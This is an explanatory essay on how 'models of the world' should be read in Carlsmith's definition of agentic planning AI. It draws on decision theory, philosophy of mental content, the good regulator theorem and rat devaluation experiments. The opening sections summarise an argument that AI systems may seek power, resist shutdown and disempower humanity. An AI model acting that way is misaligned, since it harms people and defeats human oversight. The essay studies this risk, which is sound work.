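# What counts as a model of the world in the definition of agentic planning AI

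## The definition and the argument it serves

Agentic planning is a term from the debate over whether humans could lose control of advanced AI. A system engages in it when it makes plans and carries them out, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave this definition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Agentic planning is one of three properties he uses to identify the AI systems that could, in his view, cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

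Carlsmith does not separately define "models of the world". The meaning of the phrase matters because many things carry some information about their surroundings. A thermostat registers the temperature of a room, a chess program stores the position of the pieces, and a person booking a flight knows roughly how airports work. All three have a model of the world on a loose enough reading, but a stricter reading would exclude the thermostat and perhaps the chess program.

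### The argument in six premises

Carlsmith worries that an artificial agent whose objectives conflict with ours might work against the people trying to repair the damage it causes, unlike a crashed aeroplane or a leaking reactor. This could happen if power helps with most objectives and capable planners with problematic objectives therefore seek it by default, a hypothesis called instrumental convergence. He sets out the argument in six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it.

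1. It will become possible, and affordable, to build "APS" systems: advanced, planning and strategically aware.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet in use, will be much harder to build than APS systems that do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some APS systems in use will meet inputs on which they seek power in unintended and very damaging ways, because of problems with their objectives. (Carlsmith suggests more than $1 trillion of damage in total as the mark.)
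5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and each later premise a probability conditional on the earlier ones. These multiplied to about a 5% chance of a catastrophe of this kind by 2070. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

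That 65% depends on what counts as an APS system, and so in part on what counts as a model of the world. If almost any information about the environment counts, the first premise becomes easier to believe. The third and fourth become harder to believe, because they are about how prone such systems are to seek power, and a system with so thin a world model may have nothing in it that connects power with its objectives. Under a more demanding definition, the first premise is harder to believe because fewer systems qualify, but there is more reason to worry about those that do. The definition has to stay the same throughout the argument.

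### The three properties

A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done very well, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The "system" may be many smaller systems working together, as long as they more or less fully automate the tasks. He deliberately set this bar below human-level general intelligence, and he accepts that some systems above it might not be very threatening, even in large numbers.

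In his summary of the argument, Carlsmith writes that APS systems have *agentic planning*, meaning that they pursue objectives by making plans and carrying them out, and that they base those plans on "models of the world". He says he sees little difference between this and plain agency. He prefers the word "planning" because people readily say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but are less tempted to say that it is planning to.

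*Strategic awareness* further requires that the same models, which the system uses to make its plans, represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

Two of the three properties involve world models. The second requires the system to have them and plan with them, and the third sets out what they have to cover.

### States, actions, policies and plans

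Carlsmith explains planning in terms of actions, policies and outcomes. His definition is easier to analyze with the slightly larger vocabulary of sequential decision theory. Much of that vocabulary is common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from reward. One example, set on a wet morning, is enough to explain the terms.

A woman has to be at the dentist at nine. It is 8:40 and raining, and she is standing at a bus stop with no bus in sight. Those facts make up the *state*, which is the situation in as much detail as matters for what happens next. She can wait ten minutes or phone for a taxi, and these options are her *actions*. She wants to be on time, and perhaps also not to spend too much, and this is her *objective*.

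The *transition function*, which textbooks write as T(s′ | s, a), is the probability of each possible next state s′, given the present state s and the action a she takes. For any one state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that if she waits, there is a 0.6 chance that by 8:50 she is on a bus that will get her there in time, and a 0.4 chance that she is still at the stop. If she phones for a taxi now, she will be on time with probability 0.9. If she phones at 8:50 instead, the probability falls to 0.5.

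A *plan* is a course of action that she settles on ahead of time, and it can branch. One plan is to wait until 8:50 and then phone for a taxi if no bus has come. Using the transition function, she can work out before acting that this plan will get her there on time with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Phoning at once gives 0.9, but waiting costs her a taxi fare only four times in ten. If she cares only about punctuality, she should phone now, and if the fare matters enough to her, she should wait. The odds are the same in both cases and only the objective differs. People often make the same separation when they explain an action partly by what someone wanted and partly by what she thought would happen.

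A *policy* is any rule that takes a system from its situation to its next action. "If it is raining at 8:40, phone for a taxi" is a small piece of a policy. The woman might have arrived at it by doing the sum above, or she might have been late a few times, tried taxis, and fallen into a habit without knowing the odds. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the first way of choosing *model-based* and the second *model-free*. An onlooker who saw her phone for a taxi on one wet morning could not tell which she was using, but a change in the odds would show the difference. If she heard that taxi drivers were on strike, she would change her mind straight away if she was doing the sum, but if she was acting from habit she might go on phoning until taxis had failed to come a few times.

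### What Carlsmith counts as planning

Carlsmith's report begins its section on agentic planning (2.1.2) with human examples. People plan a trip from New York to San Francisco and then take it, reason about the safest way to cut down a tree and then fell it, and design a component of a particle collider. Carlsmith says this is centrally what he means by agentic planning. He contrasts it with pulling one's hand away from a hot stove, which seems more like a reflex than the execution of a plan.

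However, he does not put much weight on the contrast. All complex cognition consists of many simple steps, so finding that some behaviour is made of rules of thumb would not settle whether it resembles planning a trip. Behaviour can resemble planning a trip to different degrees and in several ways, including how sophisticated and flexible the models and plans are. He also leaves open how much of human life is like the trip and how much is like the stove.

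Then comes the passage that bears most directly on world models. We tend to think of this kind of cognition, Carlsmith writes, as having two parts:

- (a) using a model of the world that represents causal relationships between actions (or outputs, or policies) and outcomes, in order to
- (b) select the actions, outputs or policies whose outcomes rate highly by various criteria, such as the system's objectives.

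For the woman at the bus stop, (a) is her understanding of what would happen if she waited or phoned, and (b) is her choice between the two. Part (a) is close to a transition function, but it links actions to outcomes that may be many steps away, while a transition function covers one step at a time. Carlsmith also does not say that (a) has to contain probabilities. Some algorithms carry out (a) and (b) quite literally, for example by searching over possible sequences of actions and evaluating them, or by working backwards from a desired end state.

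Carlsmith opens the passage with a hedge, "we tend to think of." He is describing how people explain one another, and is not yet claiming that planners have an internal part that corresponds to (a). He acknowledges that people dispute whether even humans "actually" do (a) and (b), and he takes no side. He requires no particular algorithm or form of representation. A system only has to come "close enough" to (a) and (b), at some level of abstraction, to justify similar predictions about it.

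He then lists ten things he does not assume, most of which concern the system's objectives and the scope of its planning. The system need not contain an explicit objective function, and thinking of it as maximising expected utility need not be helpful. Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or constant. It may plan only in some circumstances, or only when given a task, and outsiders may find it hard to tell that it is planning.

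A few items on the list, though, affect what the model can be. A planner need not be able to learn while in use, so its model could stay fixed after training. It may consist of many interacting systems, none of which plans agentically, and then the model may not sit in any single component. Its plans may concern how to spend its own cognitive resources on a task, so the "world" in its model could include the planner itself. A system that can only answer questions can still qualify, which means that producing a sentence counts as an action.

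Carlsmith leaves so much open because he wants the definition to pick out the kind of goal-directed thinking that makes arguments about the usefulness of power relevant to how a system behaves. In a footnote he considers dropping the vocabulary of agency and arguing instead from how systems generalise after a given sort of training. He is open to that, but he feels the argument is strongest when it relies on an expectation that something like agentic planning will develop. He also names muddiness in these concepts as one of his top candidates for how the whole line of argument might mislead. That seems right, and "models of the world" is a reasonable place to look for such muddiness.

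Generating a plan is not enough to count as agentic planning. Carlsmith imagines a language model that receives the opening words of a statement of an excellent business plan and writes the rest. The text may describe a very good plan and draw on a lot of knowledge about business, but the system does not qualify unless it produces the plan in order to select outputs or actions that promote its own objectives.

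### The systems he counts in, counts out and leaves open

Carlsmith, writing in April 2021, then sorts some cases, including AI systems of that period. MuZero, AlphaZero, AlphaGo and AlphaStar are game-playing systems from DeepMind, and GPT-3 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

| System | What it does | Agentic planner? |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Learns a model of a game (chess, Go, shogi, Atari) in order to plan its moves | Yes |
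| AlphaZero, AlphaGo | Plan moves in board games | Yes |
| Various self-driving cars | Plan routes and predict behaviour on the road | Yes, on Carlsmith's understanding of them at the time |
| Thermostats, bottlecaps, forest fires, balls rolling down hills, robots twitching at random | Regulate, seal, burn, roll, twitch | No |
| AlphaStar | Plays the strategy game StarCraft with complex, flexible strategies over long stretches | Open |
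| A system like GPT-3 | Predicts human-written text | Open |

According to Carlsmith, the things in the fourth row fail because they do nothing close enough to planning with a model of the world in pursuit of the outcomes they cause. He credits one of them, the forest fire, to the researcher Katja Grace, who often uses fire as an example of something that lacks agency yet meets many proposed definitions of it. A fire tends to bring about a certain kind of result fairly robustly when conditions vary. So reliably producing an outcome is not enough for Carlsmith, and the fire fails because it lacks (a) and (b).

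Carlsmith counts MuZero, AlphaGo and AlphaZero under his definition without commenting on the different ways they got their models. MuZero learned its model from play, while the designers of AlphaGo and AlphaZero built in the rules of their games, which determine the position that follows each move. A model therefore seems to count whether the system learned it or its designers supplied it.

Carlsmith regards it as an open question whether AlphaStar, despite its strong and far-sighted play, does something close enough to explicitly representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting in light of them. He can imagine that something like agentic planning goes on as a system like GPT-3 generates text, but the outputs people have seen "need not tell us directly". He adds that the extent of world-modelling in much animal behaviour is similarly unclear. All these doubts seem to concern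 what happens inside the system or the animal, which is a little surprising, since he has just declined to impose any constraint on what happens there.

### Strategic awareness and the "what would happen if" questions

The third property, strategic awareness, sets a more specific requirement for a system's models (section 2.1.3 of Carlsmith's report). An agentic planner has it if the models it uses in planning are broad, informed and sophisticated enough to represent the effects of gaining and keeping different forms of power. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, but Carlsmith offers a rough test. The models should allow the system to answer certain "what would happen if" questions about as well as humans can. One of his examples is about the system getting more computing power, and another is about its trying to stop humans from turning it off.

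AlphaGo fails this test because its models cover only the Go board, so it can't predict the effects of having a second data centre. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too. As he understood them, they combined long-range route planning over a fairly limited model of the world with short-term predictions of what others on the road would do. He notes that he had not investigated this.

Carlsmith writes that even if a system like GPT-3 had suitably sophisticated models, to qualify it would have to *use* them in generating plans. A system could therefore hold a lot of accurate information about data centres, shutdown procedures and the people in charge of them, and still lack strategic awareness if that information plays no part in how it chooses what to do.

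### Did the wording change later?

Carlsmith has restated the argument more than once, and the restatements are looser. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk he gave to a student group in March 2022, he described agentic planning without mentioning models, saying that the systems are agents that pursue objectives and make plans for doing so. He put the modelling in the third property, strategic awareness, which required that the systems understand the world well enough to notice and model what seeking power would do for their objectives, and to respond to any resulting incentives. On that version, agentic planning alone does not require a world model. The talk is limited evidence, since Carlsmith told the audience that basically everything in it was already in the report in one form or another, but it does show that he was comfortable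 leaving the modelling requirement to the third property.

Carlsmith also cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad reproduces the short version's premises, but he drops their conditional form and labels each one. The phrase in the first premise there is only "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems", which also appears in the abstract of the 2021 report. The short version is more compressed, but it keeps the three APS properties and still ties planning to models of the world. It does not narrow down what a model is, and the detail that could do so is in the 2021 text.

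### Three readings of one phrase

That text gives some support to three readings of "models of the world", listed here roughly in order of how demanding they are.

On the *tracking reading*, a world model is any internal information that varies systematically with the environment. Carlsmith's text suggests this reading, since he requires no particular form of representation and often describes models by what they cover. For example, he faults AlphaGo's model for covering only the board, and he allows that a language model might have sophisticated models it never plans with. These passages seem to treat a model as a body of knowledge, which a system can have without using it.

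On the *action-outcome reading*, a world model is a representation of which outcomes follow from which actions. This reading is closest to the wording of part (a), which refers to causal relationships between actions and outcomes. Even accurate information about the environment would not be enough if it left out the system's own possible actions. For example, a barometer's reading varies with the weather but carries no information about what would happen if the barometer did something else.

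On the *query reading*, a world model is a set of predictive states that a planning process consults about actions not yet taken. Carlsmith's "what would happen if" questions suggest this reading, since he wants a system to have models that would let it answer them and to use "those same models" in generating plans. The search algorithms he mentions work this way, and so does MuZero, which he describes as learning its model *in order to* plan. The woman at the bus stop satisfies this reading if she considers what would happen with the taxi and with the bus before she phones. If she has the odds in memory but phones out of habit, she does not satisfy it that morning.

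## Reading one: any information that tracks the environment

The tracking reading is the least demanding of the three and the easiest to make precise. In information theory, *mutual information* measures how much one thing reveals about another. On the tracking reading, a system has a model of its environment if the mutual information between some state inside it and some state outside it is greater than zero.

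The calculation starts from *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If E is a feature of the environment that takes the value e with probability p(e), its entropy is H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e). The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and the toss of a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between E and an internal state M is then

I(E; M) = H(E) − H(E | M)

where H(E | M) is the uncertainty about E that remains, on average, for someone who knows M.

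Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that expand at different rates. The strip bends as the room warms until it breaks the heater's circuit. Suppose the room is equally likely to be cold or warm, and the strip is in the right position 95% of the time in both cases. Looking at the strip reduces an observer's uncertainty about the room from 1 bit to −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits. The strip therefore carries about 0.71 bits of information about the room, so on the tracking reading the thermostat has a very small model of the world.

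Many other things also meet this condition. The needle of a fuel gauge varies with the level in the tank, and the number of rings in a tree stump varies with the age of the tree. The ring count is imperfect, since a very bad season may leave no ring.

Mutual information is also an odd test for a model for two reasons. First, it is symmetric, so the room carries 0.71 bits about the strip and would count as a model of it. Second, it does not measure accuracy. A strip with its contacts reversed would be in the wrong position 95% of the time but carry the same 0.71 bits. Strategic awareness, though, requires models that represent the effects of power with reasonable accuracy, so at least some of the models Carlsmith has in mind must be capable of being inaccurate.

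### Could the strip be wrong?

Philosophers met this difficulty when they tried to explain how a thought comes to be about anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* highlights Fred Dretske, whose *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) started from the mathematical theory of information. Dretske required one state to make the other certain, at least given some background conditions, which is much stricter than requiring a positive number of bits.

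The thermostat above fails that test, since a bent strip makes it only 95% likely that the room is warm. Nearly everything in nature fails it too, as Artiga and Sebastián point out in *Informational Theories of Content*. They add that the requirement rules out misrepresentation, because a brain state can then represent a state of affairs only if that state of affairs holds. If a bent strip made it certain that the room was warm, the strip could never be bent in a cold room.

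More recent informational theories don't require certainty. They allow a mismatch between the strip and the room, but they still need to explain which mismatches are mistakes. If sunlight falls on the thermostat and bends the strip while the room is cold, the bend could be a mistake about the room, or it could mean "warm room or sun on the strip" and be correct. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Jerry Fodor, who gave it its best-known form, was concerned with minds, where the question is why a thought that both dogs and badly lit foxes can cause is about dogs rather than dogs-or-foxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution.

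A common answer is that what a state represents depends on its function, or on the function of the systems that use it, as in the theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. The strip's function is to respond to the temperature of the room, so it misrepresents that temperature when sunlight heats it. This seems to me the right sort of answer for tree rings, which don't count as representations because they don't have the function of recording the tree's age.

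The thermostat and the fuel gauge still qualify, because their manufacturers gave them functions. Requiring that a model can be wrong therefore improves this reading but makes it only slightly stricter.

### Ramsey's objection to detectors

The philosopher William Ramsey raises a more basic objection in *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He complains that people increasingly use "representation" to mean little more than an inner or causally relevant state. He asks readers to imagine a purely mechanical account of some mental capacity. The account will include internal states that respond to particular inputs, and by a popular usage those states represent those inputs, which makes the account representational. Ramsey takes this as a sign that something has gone wrong, because the claim that minds work by representing things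 is supposed to be an interesting one that could prove false.

Ramsey calls one usage of "representation" the receptor notion. As Akagi explains in *Representation Re-construed*, it allows a state to represent whatever regularly and reliably causes it. The notion covers cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges, cells in a frog's brain that respond to flies, and the mechanism with which a Venus flytrap detects its prey. Ramsey does not deny that these states carry information but argues, in Sprevak's summary, that scientists could redescribe them as causal relays or dispositions and carry on much as before. For example, a flytrap shuts when an insect touches its hairs, and adding that the plant represents the insect seems to teach us nothing more.

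The same goes for the thermostat. A repairman who knows that the strip bends and opens the circuit needs no theory of what the strip represents. If "models of the world" only means tracking, the phrase adds very little to Carlsmith's definition, and his argument loses whatever support the phrase was meant to give it.

Akagi tries to save the receptor notion by restricting it to systems that scientists construe as organisms, which he thinks fits how they use the word. That would exclude thermostats, but it doesn't help much with AI, because we would then have to decide whether to construe a program as an organism.

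### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, the cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved roughly that every system that controls its environment well must contain a model of it. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its surroundings. If they were right, an AI system's competence would be enough to show that it has a model, and there would be no need to argue about what is inside it.

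Their setup has three variables. S is the state of the system that needs regulating, R is what the regulator does, and Z is the outcome, which S and R jointly determine. Their example is a hunter shooting at a pheasant, where S covers the motion of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes. A regulator is good if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, and among equally good regulators they prefer the simplest.

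A heating controller with an outdoor sensor shows how the proof works. (An ordinary thermostat measures the room temperature, which is the outcome. Conant and Ashby call this error-controlled regulation and consider it inferior because the temperature has to drift before the thermostat responds.) Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold or mild. The room is comfortable if the controller turns the heater on in cold weather or leaves it off in mild weather, and chilly if it leaves the heater off in cold weather.

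1. Suppose the controller always leaves the heater off in mild weather, but in cold weather it chooses at random, with equal chances. The room is comfortable with probability 0.75 and chilly with probability 0.25, so the entropy of the outcome is about 0.81 bits.
2. Shifting probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers entropy. If the controller heats more often in cold weather, the entropy falls, and if it always heats, the entropy is 0.
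3. The same move works for any regulator that produces different outcomes in the same state of the system. So the best regulator must produce a single outcome for each state.
4. Some randomness may survive this. If there are two heaters and either would make the room comfortable, choosing between them at random does no harm. Conant and Ashby regard this as needless complexity, and they remove it by picking one heater.

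The theorem shows only that the remaining rule assigns one action to each state of the system, or R = h(S). Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's states "seen through a mapping". They accept that other, unnecessarily complex regulators may do just as well without being models in this sense. They also admit that isomorphism, or sameness of structure, seems to have as many definitions as "model" does.

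The mapping h can be any function, including a constant. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani imagines a golfer on ground that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The simplest good regulator holds the putter at a fixed angle, say 63 degrees, wherever the hole is. That angle is a function of the hole's location, so it counts as a model of the location under Conant and Ashby's definition. But a constant has no entropy, so the angle carries 0 bits of information about the hole. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a model even in the sense of information that tracks the environment.

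Requiring more information does not obviously help. Control theorists later proved a family of stricter results called the internal model principle. In the version Thobani examines, each state of the environment must correspond to a different state of the controller. He points out that a bicycle's suspension spring can meet this condition. The height of the ground under the wheel determines the force on the spring, which determines the spring's length, so in his idealised case the height can be worked out exactly from the length. But nothing uses the length to predict the ground, and the spring can't show what is coming before the wheel reaches it. Thobani concludes that a genuine model has to make predictions that an agent can use.

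### When a regulator does need a model

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth asks what conditions would force a regulator to store a model. He first removes the regulator's direct access to the system's state S, so that it has to work from some input X. Even then, the theorem shows only that a good regulator behaves as if it had worked out S from X. It could still go straight from X to an action.

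His main repair changes the timing so that the regulator receives X, stores a summary M, and only then receives a second input, Y, which determines what problem it has to solve. It acts using only M and Y, and it has to store as little as possible without making worse decisions.

A controller for a holiday cottage receives a weather forecast in the evening and an instruction from the owner in the morning. If the only possible instruction is to turn on the heating when frost is more likely than not, the controller doesn't need to distinguish a 60% chance of frost from a 95% chance. If the owner might also ask it to drain the pipes when frost is at least 90% likely, it does. With enough possible instructions, every difference in the probability of frost matters to at least one of them, so M, the controller's summary of the forecast, has to preserve every difference. Two forecasts that imply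 the same probability never call for different actions, so M should not distinguish between them. M therefore corresponds one-to-one with the probability distribution over the weather given the forecast.

This is a much better candidate for a world model than a fixed putter, but it depends on demanding conditions. The regulator must make optimal decisions and have reason to store as little information as possible, the information must arrive in stages, and the later problems must be varied enough. There is no reason to expect a model in a thermostat with one job and no need for memory. A trained AI system with many tasks might come closer, but it would still be an approximation, since nobody expects training to produce perfect decisions with minimal storage.

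### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take a different approach and prove a theorem that covers all good regulators, but the model is no longer a property of the regulator alone.

Virgo and colleagues describe an agent and its environment as two coupled machines. The agent's state determines its action, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and the agent's state updates. An observer picks a *good set* of joint states to represent the agent's goal. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty subset that the pair never leaves once inside. The observer can then attribute to the agent, in each of its states, the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with that agent state in the subset. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs update consistently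 as readings arrive.

A thermostat can illustrate this. Suppose a room warms by 1°C per step when the heater is on and cools by 1°C when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off at 24°C and on at 20°C, and otherwise leaves it alone. The good set is 19 to 25°C. An observer can say that the thermostat believes the room is between 19 and 23°C in its "on" state and between 21 and 25°C in its "off" state. These beliefs stay true after each step. For example, if the heater is on at 23°C, the room reaches 24°C and the thermostat switches off, and 24°C is within the "off" range.

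Another observer could attribute narrower beliefs to the thermostat, 20 to 23°C for "on" and 21 to 24°C for "off", and these would work equally well. Virgo and colleagues think it makes little sense to ask which beliefs the thermostat really has if the question is only about the thermostat itself, although the patterns that make the interpretations possible are real.

Under the theorem, almost anything can be said to have a model, because some models are almost empty. Their own hard case is a doorstop, which has one state and does nothing. An observer can still attribute to it a single unchanging belief about the door. They call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's beliefs, which change as clues come in, but they leave open how to measure the difference. Regulation itself also sets little limit, since an observer can call anything a good regulator by counting every possible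 state as good.

### A stricter test for neural networks

Another way to strengthen the tracking reading is to require that a system's internal states be *structural representations*, which resemble what they stand for in the way a map resembles a town. But Artiga (2026) argues in *Understanding Structural Representations* that, however this idea is interpreted, it is unclear whether it can keep the notion of representation from becoming trivial.

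*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a definition that researchers can test. A network receives data about the world and computes intermediate numbers, called *activations*, to produce its output. The activations contain a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can read a simplified state of the world from them. In the paper's example, a network controls a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the data come from a camera, and the simplified state is the robot's position on a floor plan. If a simple function of the activations gives that position, the network contains a model of it.

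The word "simple" matters because a complicated enough function could do all the interesting work itself. Li and colleagues add further conditions against triviality:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read the same thing straight from the input. Counts of which words appear together already contain a rough linear map of some social and geographical facts, so finding those facts inside a network that received the counts would show little.
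- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can read it from the output. A network whose task is to label the sentiment of a text will obviously contain information about sentiment.
- It is *causal* if some aspect of the output depends on it. Otherwise a researcher might find information that the network never uses.

Li and colleagues' main example is a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons predicted very accurately whether a review was positive or negative. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed the neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. Li and colleagues treat the neuron as a model of one thing in the world, the reviewer's feelings. They mention a later paper that questioned the neuron's role in prediction, but they find its results unclear.

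The thermostat passes only the causal test, although nobody designed these conditions for it. Its input is the temperature, so anything that can be learned from the strip can be read directly from the input, and the state of the heater shows the position of the strip. Li and colleagues would also exclude a program that predicts the next board in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, even though its predictions would always be correct.

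But their definition covers only the state of the world, and they say they leave the effects of actions to future work. The causal condition can be misleading here because it concerns the model's effect on the network's output, not the output's effect on anything else. The sentiment neuron influences what the network writes, but the definition doesn't require the network to represent how a reader would react.

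### Does anything fail?

Without the extra conditions, almost everything that acts satisfies the tracking reading. If a system's actions vary with its surroundings, and the surroundings can affect those actions only through its internal states, then those states must carry at least as much information about the surroundings as the actions do (the data-processing inequality). Any system that reacts to its environment therefore satisfies the reading, including the thermostat and plausibly the forest fire, both of which Carlsmith says are not planners.

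On this reading, even a system with no senses can have a model of the world. The tension left in a wind-up toy car's spring varies with how far the car has travelled across the floor. A robot that twitches at random has internal states that vary with the position of its own arm, so it has a model if the arm's effects on the room count as part of the environment. A system lacks a model only if its internal state never varies, like that of a fan that always runs at one speed, or has no connection with anything outside it.

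Li and colleagues' conditions would exclude most of these cases. But a network could meet all of them without representing anything about what would happen if it took one action instead of another, which is what part (a) of Carlsmith's description of planning is about.

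## Reading two: a mapping from actions to outcomes

On the action-outcome reading, a system has to represent what its actions lead to. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) is the natural way to write this down, because it covers every action open to the system, including actions the system has never taken. Outcomes several steps away follow by chaining. The probability that action a and then action a′ lead from s to s″ is

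Σ T(s″ | s′, a′) · T(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over every state s′ that could come in between. The woman at the bus stop did this kind of sum when she worked out her chances of being on time if she waited first.

A modest version of this reading is enough, on which something inside the system represents the outcome of each of at least two actions it could take. Carlsmith's text does not require the mapping to cover the whole world, and no system could hold one that did. The thermostat fails even the modest version, because nothing in it represents what the heater would do to the room. From what we know of them, the tree stump, the wind-up car and the network that tracks a reviewer's feelings fail too.

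Conant and Ashby's good regulator need not be a model in this sense either. Its rule, R = h(S), maps states to actions, so it is a policy. A regulator could follow the best possible rule without containing any information about the outcomes of its actions.

Carlsmith's wording also requires the relationship between actions and outcomes to be causal. Records might show that people who phone for taxis are late more often than people who wait for the bus, because they phone only when they are already late. A system that learned this pattern could predict lateness well without representing how phoning affects lateness.

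### Habits, values and outcomes

A student can spend her Saturdays either washing up in a restaurant for a meal or delivering leaflets for £10. She values each reward at 10 units. We can imagine three versions of her that differ only in what they have stored.

- One has stored a bare policy, "do each job half the time", and nothing else.
- One has stored *action values*, a number for each action. Both numbers are 10, and she has forgotten what she got for the work.
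- One has stored outcomes: washing up brings a meal, and leaflets bring £10. She has stored separately how much a meal and £10 are worth to her.

On an ordinary Saturday, all three versions behave alike, choosing each job about half the time. Then the currency collapses one Friday night, making £10 worth 0. The version that stores outcomes combines this news with her knowledge that leaflets bring £10, so she washes up the next morning. The version that stores action values still values both jobs at 10 and may well go out with the leaflets.

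She learns only by doing it. A common rule for learning action values is

new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value)

where the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2, one worthless Saturday lowers the value of leaflets from 10 to 8, and from then on she prefers washing up. If the leaflets had started at 15, she would have needed two worthless Saturdays, since the value would fall to 12 and then to 9.6. The version with the bare policy doesn't even have a number to correct, so some other process would have to change her habit.

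Telling the version with action values about the collapse would not be enough for her to correct them. Suppose the restaurant also gives tips, and her value of 10 for washing up came from a meal worth 7 and tips worth 3. The correct value after the collapse is 7, but she can't work this out from the number 10, which could also have come from a meal worth 10 and no tips. Drummond and Niv (2024), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, make this point about model-free learning in general. They explain that nobody can separate out the part of a stored value that ought to change, because the algorithm never stored the breakdown.

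The equation behind action values shows what goes missing. The neuroscientists Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, write the value of taking action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the value of a final state is simply its reward. A model-based system stores the transition function and the rewards, and it works out Q when it has to choose. A model-free system stores only Q. Many combinations of transitions and rewards give the same Q, so there is no way back from the number to the outcomes.

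This reading should require the system to represent outcomes separately from how good they are. A value of 10 for delivering leaflets does predict one result of delivering them, 10 units of reward, but if that were enough, every system that learns action values would have a world model. Carlsmith separates the model, part (a), from the rating of outcomes, part (b), which counts against treating reward as an outcome. An action value is the result of the rating, and it no longer contains anything that different criteria could rate. Treating reward as an outcome would also erase the difference between model-based and model-free choice, which has measurable effects.

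### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists argued about this long before anyone described it with transition functions. According to Drummond and Niv, Edward Thorndike believed that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response but is not part of what the animal learns, so a rat that has learned to press a lever has not learned that the lever gives food. Edward Tolman believed that animals learn something more like a map, which includes what their actions lead to. On the action-outcome reading, a rat that learns as Tolman described has a model, while one that learns as Thorndike described has only a policy.

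The student's story contains a test that can also be run on animals. An experimenter trains an animal to work for a reward, makes the reward worthless away from the place of work, and then sees whether the animal still works for it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, did this with hungry rats. The rats earned one type of food by pressing a lever and received another type without pressing it. Adams and Dickinson then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had earned, and the control group an aversion to the other type. Finally, both groups could press the lever again, but no food came.

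The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. They had never received a food they disliked after pressing the lever, and the test gave no food, so no bad experience could have weakened a link between the lever and pressing. An aversion treatment might make any rat less eager to work, but the control group had an aversion to the free food, which later tests confirmed was about as strong. In one of the two experiments, the rats received both foods in strict alternation within each session, so a general dislike of the place should have affected both groups equally. The most natural explanation is that the rats had learned which food the lever gave.

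Adams later showed that this depends on training. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), he reported that rats with much more practice kept pressing for a food that had lost its value. According to Drummond and Niv, short training in such experiments might be four daily sessions and extensive training fifteen. During training, a rat that presses because it expects a particular food and a rat that presses from habit can look much the same, as the three students did before the currency collapsed.

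Later experiments found less separation between habit and foresight. Daw and colleagues report that rats stay sensitive to devaluation even after long training if they have two actions that earn two different foods. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. The experimenters trained the rats hungry and tested them full. The full rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less, as if pulling the chain, the step closest to the food, depended on its outcome while pressing the lever was a habit.

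Daw and colleagues proposed an explanation that uses both kinds of reinforcement learning. They represent the simple lever task as a small tree. Pressing the lever leads to a state where food is in the tray, and entering the tray from there leads to a state where the rat has the food, with a reward of 1. The other moves lead to no reward. A *tree-search* controller stores these links and follows them to compute the value of pressing, so when the food becomes worthless, that value falls from 1 to 0. A *caching* controller stores only the value of pressing, which stays at 1 until the rat presses the lever and finds that the food is worthless.

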